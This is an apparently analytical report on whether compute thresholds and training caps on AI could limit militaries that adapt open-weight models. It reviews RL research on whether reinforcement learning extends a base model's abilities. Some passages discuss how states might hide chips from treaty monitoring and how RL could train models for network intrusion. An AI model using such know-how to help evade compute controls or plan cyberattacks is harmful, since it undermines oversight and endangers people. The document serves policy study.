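Epoch AI's own forecast can be used against the whole argument. Reasoning training used little compute in 2024 because developers were starting from almost nothing. If a developer begins with post-training at 1% of pretraining compute and increases it tenfold every four months, the two are equal after eight months. At that point, tripling post-training doubles the total. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that the fast growth could not last much more than a year, and that developers would go back to increasing total training compute. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. RL on that scale would need large numbers of chips for a long time, and a regulator could control it in much the same way as pretraining.

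The limited public evidence from 2026 mostly supports this case. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor says 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and RL. If the other 15% was Moonshot's, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as went into the base model. A rule that counted only Moonshot's run would have missed most of the total. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has fixed its pretraining problems, so it can now scale both pretraining and later training.

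Composer 2.5 is the nearest public equivalent to a strong military derivative. Cursor did not pretrain the base model, but it had its own data and tools and a clear idea of the job. Composer 2.5 came third in a ranking of coding agents by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. For the previous version, Cursor first continued pretraining to improve the model's knowledge of code, then used large-scale RL in conditions close to those of the real product (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

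The example also supports the view that pretraining still matters. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that, in the first stage, the team found that lower pretraining error led to better performance after RL. Although Cursor had done very well by adapting somebody else's base model, it decided that it needed a much larger one of its own, which it is now training from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute.

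The value of limiting RL depends on how much RL compute a military needs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* quantifies Ord's view that RL is inefficient, with about 10,000 times more RL compute needed to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. If he is right, a military that wanted a large improvement from RL would need a run large enough for others to find and control. Epoch AI replies that the data on RL scaling are limited and that the cost of reaching any level of capability falls quickly. Even on Ord's figures, the first few tenfold increases require little compute when the starting amount is tiny, and they may be all that an army with one narrow task needs.

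### Caps on later training, and an army's runs

Several researchers have suggested extending the thresholds to cover what happens after pretraining. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more compute on each answer. He suggests a two-part threshold that would cover any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, and any model above a lower figure, perhaps 10²⁴, whose post-training lets it make good use of large amounts of inference compute. He presents this as a possible way to save compute thresholds, but admits it would make the rules more complicated and the boundaries less clear.

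MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Whether these proposals would cover an army's training run depends on what the army wants to do. Suppose it starts with a base model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, about what Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model. If the model has 100 billion parameters, fine-tuning it with ten passes through ten thousand staff orders of a thousand tokens each would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A more ambitious army could use the typical 1% of pretraining compute for fine-tuning,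 or a fifth of pretraining compute for RL, the share Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model closely related to R1.

| The army's run | FLOP | Pistillo and Villalobos | Ord | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ten thousand staff orders | 6 × 10¹⁹ | Not counted | Covered only if the base model already had reasoning training | Allowed without approval |
| Fine-tuning at 1% of pretraining | 4 × 10²² | Not counted | Covered only if the base model already had reasoning training | Needs approval |
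| Reasoning training with RL at a fifth of pretraining | 8 × 10²³ | Counted, but the total stays under both the EU and the former US threshold | Covered | Banned |

Only the treaty would stop any of these runs outright, and it would stop the one most like what the leading laboratories do. It would still let the army teach the model its own formats, terms and procedures. Ord's rule would often apply before the army started, because many of the models an army would choose have already had reasoning training. But such a threshold leads to scrutiny of the model's developer, and once the developer has published the parameters, the army can do what it likes with them.

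The treaty would also make larger runs hard to do in secret by banning groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen of the older A100s running at their rated speed would take about three months to do the fine-tuning run that needs approval and about five years to do the RL run. H100s are faster, but the RL run would still take more than a year. A single A100 could do the calculations for the staff orders in a little over two days, although the model would need several chips to fit in memory.

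A state could try to hide more chips than the treaty allows. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a facility could be before the controls in eight proposed agreements stopped working. They think inspectors could monitor known chips, and could track new ones because so few companies can make them. Finding hidden chips becomes impractical as the size threshold falls. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate facilities that held 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

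Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether the controls are technically possible, not questions of sovereignty. Those questions would be hardest to settle on a military base, where a government has the most to hide and so the most reason to refuse an inspection.

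## The case that a gate delays militaries without capping them

Even if every state admitted inspectors to its military bases and no large training run escaped inspection, military derivatives would still improve, because the compute that a given capability requires keeps falling. Some writers conclude that controls on compute delay militaries without capping them. They accept that a better base model makes a better derivative, and that training and tools can add a lot afterwards. But an army can adapt the best model it can get this year, then switch to a better one next year and reuse its data, tests and tools. A gate would then affect when the army reaches a given capability much more than whether it does.

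### Cheaper training helps leaders and followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes the process behind this view, in which a given level of AI performance becomes cheaper to reach over time. The paper defines "compute efficiency" as the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on training compute. It rises as chips do more arithmetic per dollar and better algorithms get more performance from the same arithmetic. Training a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match the model for a tenth of the price.

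Rising efficiency makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets leading developers reach higher performance on the same budget (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a middling company and a small research group, each with a fixed annual budget. The large investor is the first to train a model with a new ability, which they call Capability X. As efficiency improves, the company can train one too, and eventually so can the research group. By then the large investor usually has a better model.

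The same reasoning applies to a defence ministry. Suppose a leading laboratory uses 10²⁶ FLOP for each new model, the ministry uses 10²⁴, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given capability threefold a year. After about two years, the ministry's next model is as good as one that would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, and the laboratory's is as good as one that would have taken 10²⁷. The ministry is still a hundredfold behind, so the relative bound holds, but its own models keep improving without a cap. The laboratory pulls further ahead if it also spends more each year, as large developers have done, or keeps its best methods secret.

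A lead does not always matter, though. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, points beyond which a better model is no more useful. A voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed list of commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words. Once the leaders reach the ceiling, the followers catch up. On a military task with a low ceiling, a gate could delay an army, but the army would eventually have a system as useful as anyone else's.

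Their model is conceptual and does not estimate how fast any of this happens. It also assumes that developers use only models they have trained themselves. Open-weight models break that assumption, which helps the followers.

### How quickly a threshold wears away

A simple formula gives the speed. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

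t = ln 10 / ln r

If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, one that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. At sixfold, it takes about 1.3 years. Captain Kyle Dotterrer gives the threefold rate, without a margin of error, in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Pilz and colleagues cite older measurements of image classifiers that imply slower rates. Between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match an early classifier called AlexNet by 97.7%. In a later analysis with data up to 2022, the requirement halved every nine months.

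| Basis for the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | 4.3 years |
| Image classifiers, data to 2022 | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Modern War Institute's figure for AI | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| A faster rate, for comparison | 6 times | 1.3 years |

The plausible range is therefore wide, and the image results may be a poor guide to language models. A threshold that stays useful for four years is a much better policy than one that lasts fifteen months.

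The formula counts only algorithmic gains because a FLOP threshold doesn't depend on chip prices, but a ministry with a fixed budget also benefits from cheaper chips. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, that cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 4.2 each year, or by a factor of ten in about 1.6 years.

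Recent models suggest that followers can move faster still. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released with open weights less than six months later, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as much. The two scored 150.0 and 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. This comparison is an imperfect measure of algorithmic progress because Epoch AI marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative, the scores are not quite equal, and Moonshot may have learned from other companies' methods or their models' answers. Whatever the explanation, a regulator would still face a nearly equal model trained with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

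Regulators could lower the threshold each year in response. At the threefold rate, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three, which is below Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Each reduction would bring more ordinary developers under the rule and make a forbidden run cheaper to hide, as Rahman's cost estimates show.

Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity would avoid part of this problem. It restricts how well the base model predicts text, so a better training algorithm would not let a developer build a better base model within the limit. But a better algorithm would let more developers reach the limit cheaply, and improvements in later training would still add to what they could do with the model.

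### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An army that downloads a base model only has to wait until somebody publishes a good enough one, not until it can afford the training run. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that wait at an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the capabilities index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

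An analyst can measure this lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as an open-weight model and counting the months between the two releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. But Epoch AI's margins of error for the two scores overlap heavily (148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro), so an average over many releases is more reliable than a single pair of models.

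The method also measures only the age of the closed model that the best open model has matched, so it cannot be used to predict how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the method to a different index in June. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a version of GPT-5 that was 3.4 months old. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 by then, and nobody could yet know how long open models would take to match it.

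The lag also varies by task. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow furniture assembly in photographs, and the lag on cyber tasks may be different. A military that cares about one task would need to know the lag on that task, because an average over general tests is a weak substitute.

All these figures come from a world without a gate. If a gate stopped American companies from training better models but left open-weight developers elsewhere alone, open models could probably match the existing American ones within months. If the gate bound everyone, both groups would slow down and the lag might hardly change. A gate that covered open-weight developers but exempted a few licensed companies could widen the lag a great deal. The four-month figure is therefore an estimate of how long a military waits now, and is weak evidence of how long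 it would wait under a particular rule.

### Weights nobody can recall, and laboratories nobody else controls

Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing a model's parameters, or weights, spreads its abilities immediately and irreversibly. The developer can delete the files from its website, but not from other people's computers. In a joint report on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China say that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. They think that tracing such copies is far harder than finding a piece of equipment, and that replacing them can take months even when their owners cooperate. An army running a copy on a closed network would have no reason to cooperate.

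The best published model therefore sets a minimum capability for every military that can run it, and a gate can keep that minimum from rising but cannot lower it. If every government had agreed in May 2026 to stop all training runs, any army with enough chips could still have started from Kimi K2.6, which was roughly level with the best closed models of the previous November. Later improvements in tools and fine-tuning would have let the army do more with that model.

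A gate would keep the minimum from rising only if it bound the laboratories that publish the strongest open models, and many of them are Chinese. The House committees concluded that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. They also report that China's State Council has ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". An American limit on pretraining would not apply to Moonshot, Zhipu or DeepSeek. Even if those companies published nothing, Beijing could ask them directly for models for its armed forces.

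That supply is not guaranteed to other countries' armies. The committees note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did restrict access, armies elsewhere would be left with the models China had already published and those released by other countries.

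American measures can still slow Chinese laboratories indirectly. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* notes that many of the models that interest China's military, including DeepSeek's, were trained on chips designed in the United States, so export controls could slow their successors. The committees also claim that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, stopping progress in the United States would deprive Chinese developers of new models to copy, though how much they would lose depends on how well distillation works.

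### Which base models armed forces ask for

The clearest public evidence about military base models comes from tenders, the notices in which a military invites companies to supply goods or services. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the House report, describes three notices from the Chinese military:

- In October 2024, it asked for Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use.
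- In January 2026, it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- On 10 July, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment where personnel practise on computer systems, and wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

The GLM notice describes a military derivative almost exactly. The request for servers that could run two families of models suggests that the buyer did not want to depend on one base model. An army that expected better models to appear would behave the same way.

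A tender shows that a military office wanted a system and thought the named model was good enough to specify, but not that a supplier delivered the system, that it worked, or that anyone used it in an operation. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. They had "moderate confidence" that visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. A military has good reason to keep its most sensitive purchases out of public notices, so tenders may miss the most advanced work.

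The military evidence was a small part of the investigation, which focused on American companies that build Chinese open-weight models into their products, according to *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, some of which outsiders cannot check. Both chairmen are Republicans who want American companies to stop relying on these models, so they had a reason to stress the military connection.

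Other researchers have used similar evidence. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analysed several hundred Chinese military tenders from six months of 2025. Reuters separately reviewed procurement notices and patents but could not verify all of Cheung's tenders (Taipei Times, 2025). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) treats thousands of earlier notices as evidence of priorities and ambitions, which is about as much as tenders can support. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military, quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), says that the country's links between civilian and military research give its armed forces "an opportunity" to use private companies' breakthroughs, wording that does not claim they have done so.

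American developers also adapt open weights for military use. EdgeRunner 20B, for example, is a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned for military tasks. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains why the Pentagon might want such models even though it can buy better closed ones. The Pentagon can run open models on its own secure computers, retrain them on government data as conditions change, and hire a different company to maintain them. Control over maintenance was also one reason the Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower when it chose a new assault aircraft, since the bidder would not have provided all the technical data the Army wanted. CSIS calls its evidence for the benefits of open models preliminary.

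### What a lead of months is worth

A supporter of gating can accept all this and reply that delay alone is valuable. Pilz and colleagues point out that in zero-sum competition, where one side gains only by beating the other, a slight advantage can bring very large rewards. War often works this way. If one side's model finds a flaw in an air-defence network four months before the other side's model could, that may be enough time to exploit the flaw or repair it. The leader can also use the time to strengthen its defences against abilities that will soon spread, and it can run more copies of its model if it has more chips.

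This argument depends on which countries the gate delays. A limit that applies only to American laboratories shortens the American lead, because foreign developers keep working while the Americans wait.

A lead also has to last longer than a military takes to put a model into service. Dotterrer argues that deployment is now the decisive stage. The physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, but only nine countries have built them, because the materials are scarce and governments can control them. AI methods spread through published papers and open models, and chips are much easier to buy than enriched uranium. He estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about three months, so he thinks the advantage goes to whoever can turn a new model into a military system fastest. The Pentagon has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their public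 release.

Dotterrer gives several reasons why that may be hard. Models for ships, aircraft and forward bases must run on small computers without a reliable connection, so each new model needs adapting. The engineers who can do this work can earn far more in private companies. Officers who go through the Army's AI training programme have worse promotion prospects than the Army as a whole, and he thinks this pushes some of them out. He argues that China built its system for moving civilian technology into military use to shorten this stage. These are one officer's views, and he does not measure how long this stage takes in either military.

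Slow adoption shortens a lead only if the leader adopts more slowly than its rival. Suppose the leader's laboratories are four months ahead. If the leader takes one month to field a new model and the rival takes six, the leader has nine months of exclusive use (4 + 6 − 1). If both take a year, the leader still has four months of exclusive use, but they start later. If the leader takes a year and the rival six months, the rival fields an equally good model two months before the leader.

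Few militaries are likely to replace their models continuously, so the timing of upgrades also matters. Suppose two armies each change their base model every two years, but one did so last month and the other a year ago. Even if the second army's laboratories are four months ahead, the first army is using the newer and probably better model, and will keep that advantage until the second army upgrades.

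## Can reinforcement learning take a model past its base?

An army that adapts an open-weight model will probably want to use reinforcement learning (RL), because it can train the model on the army's own problems without anyone writing thousands of example answers. The absolute bound holds for such training if RL only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, but fails if RL can teach it to solve problems its base model never solved. Experiments since 2025 support both possibilities, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers trained and tested their models.

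### Learning from a checker

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. "Verifiable" means that a program can check each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on a piece of code. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a problem and writes a group of attempts, perhaps 16. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
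2. The checker gives each attempt a score of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the group.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

In GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek and many academic groups use, each attempt gets this weight:

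A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r_i is the attempt's score, r̄ is the group's average score, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This training includes no worked solutions, and the checker scores only the final answer, so the algorithm can only strengthen outputs the model has already produced.

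This simple procedure has produced large gains. Epoch AI reports that, besides its gain on science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 95% on the hardest level of the MATH test, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, its probable base model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence because DeepSeek published the method and applied RL directly to a pretrained model, with no fine-tuning in between. Epoch AI reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps, with about a fifth as much compute for RL as for pretraining. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), reports slightly higher figures, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

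Some of the gain comes from longer answers. R1-Zero wrote more as training went on, checking its work and trying other approaches, so it also used more inference compute. Both of DeepSeek's figures are for a single attempt at each problem, so they don't show whether the base model could have solved the same problems in a few hundred attempts.

### What the base model could already solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion to versions of each that another team had trained with RL. They added two RL models known for strong AIME results. The six test sets ranged from school word problems to competition questions. They also tested models trained for programming and for geometry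 problems with pictures.

They measured pass@k. Counting it directly from k attempts gives noisy results, so for each problem they collected a larger number of attempts, n, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the collection are all wrong. The researchers averaged the result over all the problems, with n as high as 1,024 for the harder tests.

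The RL models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME, one RL model led its base by nearly 30 points with one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

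The researchers also ran RL themselves on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tested it as training went on. These are its scores on competition problems that it had not seen in training:

| Stage of training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

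After reinforcement learning, the model's one-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, but the share of problems it could solve fell by about 5 points. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Guessing doesn't explain the result, although a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues read every correct answer to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing questions that a model could guess without reasoning, they found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge.

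Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what RL can achieve. They suggest that pretraining steers the model's attempts towards familiar kinds of reasoning, and that very different attempts are usually nonsense and score zero, so RL mostly makes the familiar kinds more frequent. In the same experiments, training on a stronger model's outputs widened the model's range of reasoning.

Some of the researchers' own results fit this conclusion less well. On MATH500, an easier test, all six RL algorithms they compared ended slightly above the base model at 256 attempts per problem (96.4 to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Their claim that the base model can already produce the answers RL-trained models give also rests partly on a close look at only two problems. They trained for a few hundred steps, and raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 slightly improved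 results when the model was allowed many attempts at test time. They left open whether much more RL would eventually overtake the base model. Their tasks also had a single answer and no interaction, whereas an army might train a model to act, see what happens and try again.

Later work found the same pattern on newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised the one-attempt score of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares 20 published RL models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics problems with a limit on the length of each answer. Where the starting model often reached the limit, 82% of the change in score came from whether the model finished its answer. Where it had enough space, RL made right answers more frequent. After eight attempts by each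 model, the problems that only the RL model solved, minus those that only the starting model solved, added at most 2.1 points on any test.

### Why one success in fifty is not enough

Suppose a base model produces a sound plan for a certain kind of river crossing 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of 256 attempts is sound is:

1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994

By the pass@k measure, the model can solve the problem, so the absolute bound still holds if RL raises the success rate to 60%.

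If checking a plan takes ten minutes, though, a staff officer will need more than eight hours on average to find a sound one from the base model (50 plans) and about 17 minutes with the trained model. If the officer can't reliably tell a sound plan from a plausible bad one, extra attempts don't help. A plan from the base model then has a 2% chance of being right and one from the trained model has a 60% chance, which is still too low for an army to act on without checking.

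The difference matters much less when a program can check the answers during use. A team trying to break into an enemy network, for example, might have a copy of it on which to test the base model's attempts until one worked. The base model would need about 30 times as many attempts as the trained one, which takes more computing time but may be quite manageable. Clever sampling can also reduce that time. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Karan and Du, who sampled a base model in a way that favoured its more probable answers and, without further training, got results close to those of RL on MATH500.

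RL is therefore most useful to an army when a model's answers can be checked during training but not in the field. A simulator records where it has placed the enemy's units, so it can score thousands of plans against those positions. In a war the officer doesn't have that information and has to rely on what the model learned in training.

### Problems the base model never solves

The example depends on the 2%. If a model never succeeds, every attempt in the group scores 0, the average is also 0, and every weight in the GRPO formula is 0. The algorithm then learns nothing from the problem. The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains both a success and a failure, which GRPO needs in order to learn, depends on the success rate p:

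1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶

| Success rate per attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts | Chance that 16 attempts give GRPO something to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 0.16% |
| 2% | 99.4% | 28% |
| 60% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A success rate of one in ten thousand is nearly as useless for training as zero, since only about 1 group of attempts in 600 would contain a right answer. This helps explain why ordinary RL tends to keep a model within what its base model could already do.

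In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty on one kind of problem. They built a benchmark called DELTA from families of programming problems that a computer can generate in large numbers. One family came from *Manufactoria*, an old browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a new text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining.

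In the most closely studied family of puzzles, a factory must accept a robot only if the robot's tape contains a given sequence of colours. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 on each of 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. RL with pass/fail scores made no progress, as the formula predicts.

The researchers then gave partial credit, testing each factory on many robots and scoring it by the share it sorted correctly. The model soon improved on this measure and then stopped, still hardly ever producing a factory that passed every test. At that point they switched back to pass/fail scores. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of the factories passed, and a researcher who stopped after 300 steps would have concluded that RL had failed. The model made roughly 350,000 attempts during this stretch, with 48 puzzles per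 step and 16 attempts per puzzle. The success rate then rose sharply, and the trained model solved all 100 test puzzles.

This result breaks the absolute bound for practical purposes, and it needed no larger base model. But the method failed on a harder *Manufactoria* family, where the partial-credit score rose a little and stalled, and the model never solved a puzzle. In another experiment, practice on related puzzles prepared the model for the colour-sequence family, while practice on unrelated puzzles of similar difficulty did not.

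Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills carry over by training the model to write programs that predict the path of a ball bouncing inside a moving container. Its success rate was 70–85% on problems like those in training, but fell below 10% on the hardest of the faster or more crowded versions. It did surprisingly well when a test combined two skills it had learned separately, succeeding 60–70% of the time on some combinations. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of solution, such as spotting a starting position that makes the ball repeat its path forever. That last result is a concern for armies, because opponents have good reason to create situations that nobody trained for.

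The best-known claim that RL can widen a model's range without such special puzzles comes from ProRL, a 2025 project that trained models for much longer than usual. Sun and colleagues cite it as evidence that RL can expand what a model can do on tasks where the base model performs poorly, specifically puzzles built from letters on a grid. They add that such results often come from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell why the model improved.

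In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ordinary mathematics problems. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to see which ones it could solve. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions for 20 to 43 problems near the edge of each model's ability. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, ran RL on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times.

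On average, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The five base models left 538 problems unsolved, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The trained versions solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base versions had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

Cai and colleagues present this as evidence for RL, but each model also received between 60 and 103 worked solutions over the three rounds, which makes it partly distillation. The researchers did not test a version with the solutions but without the RL. With ordinary RL and no teacher, Qwen3-8B went from solving 12.2% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts to solving 36.7%, a better result than their own method achieved. They didn't emphasise this, but it may be the most interesting result for the absolute bound.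 AIME has only 30 problems a year, though, so the gain is about seven problems.

### What decides whether the range grows

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied what a model learns through RL, using a task simple enough to inspect every step. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used RL to train it to reduce a long string to a single letter. The harder problems needed more steps than the model had room to write.

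The pretrained model solved 17.5% of the test problems within 1,024 attempts, and none at the two hardest levels. After RL, the model could reliably solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had started to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a". It reused these shortcuts on new problems. Nobody had shown it the shortcuts, and the reward depended only on the final letter and the answer's format. The researchers found a similar effect in a Qwen3 model that simplified logic circuits.

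In this experiment, RL combined existing skills in a way the base model practically never did. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues, from different experiments, that a model trained on sub-tasks it can solve builds longer chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. These results help reconcile the two sides, because the skills come from pretraining but a model can do new things with them. The results need some care, though, because Abdulsalam and colleagues made problems hard by limiting the space for an answer. With more space, the pretrained model might have solved some of them by the ordinary route.

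Other results show how much the outcome depends on the task:

- On BoxNet, a reasoning task where the base model rarely succeeds, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL on mathematics problems raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On most mathematics tests, the same kind of training lowered it.
- In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters learned to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. Within 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of about 300 test problems after RL and 85.7% before. The RL model alone solved 33 problems, and the starting model alone solved one.

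AuXSpec is probably the closest of these experiments to a professional task. The gap between the starting model and the RL model was still narrowing at 256 attempts, so it might have narrowed further with more. But the starting model would have needed more than 256 attempts to match what the RL model did in eight.

According to a 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, the current consensus is that the effect of RL depends on how far a task is from the base model's ability. If the model already succeeds at the task, RL makes it more reliable. If the task is near the edge of its ability, RL may produce something new. If the task is far beyond that edge, RL has nothing to reinforce. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) adds that training time may also matter, since a model's range could shrink early in training and grow again later.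 That would fit both Yue and colleagues' short runs and the long flat stretch in DELTA, but it doesn't prove that either would have ended differently.

Nearly all these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They disprove the absolute bound as a general rule, but support it as a rough guide to the effect of a few hundred steps of pass/fail training on mathematics. They support the relative bound better. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. Copies that solved more problems within a given number of attempts before RL generally solved more afterward. This agrees with what Cursor's engineers found when they built Composer 2. A better base model gives RL more successes to learn from, so more tasks can be learned from pass/fail scores alone.

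### What a military task has to offer

Guo and colleagues say that RL needs hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute. For an army, the checker is likely to be the main difficulty. Officers can't mark hundreds of thousands of attempts, so a task needs a simulator or some other automatic test. If the base model almost never succeeds, the test must also give partial credit.

Some military work meets these conditions. A program can check whether an attack on a practice network worked and give partial credit for getting past the outer defences. A logistics simulator can count the lorries that arrive and measure the fuel they use. There is no such test for a commander's judgement about whether an enemy general is bluffing. Even a historical record of what the general did would not show what would have happened after a different decision.

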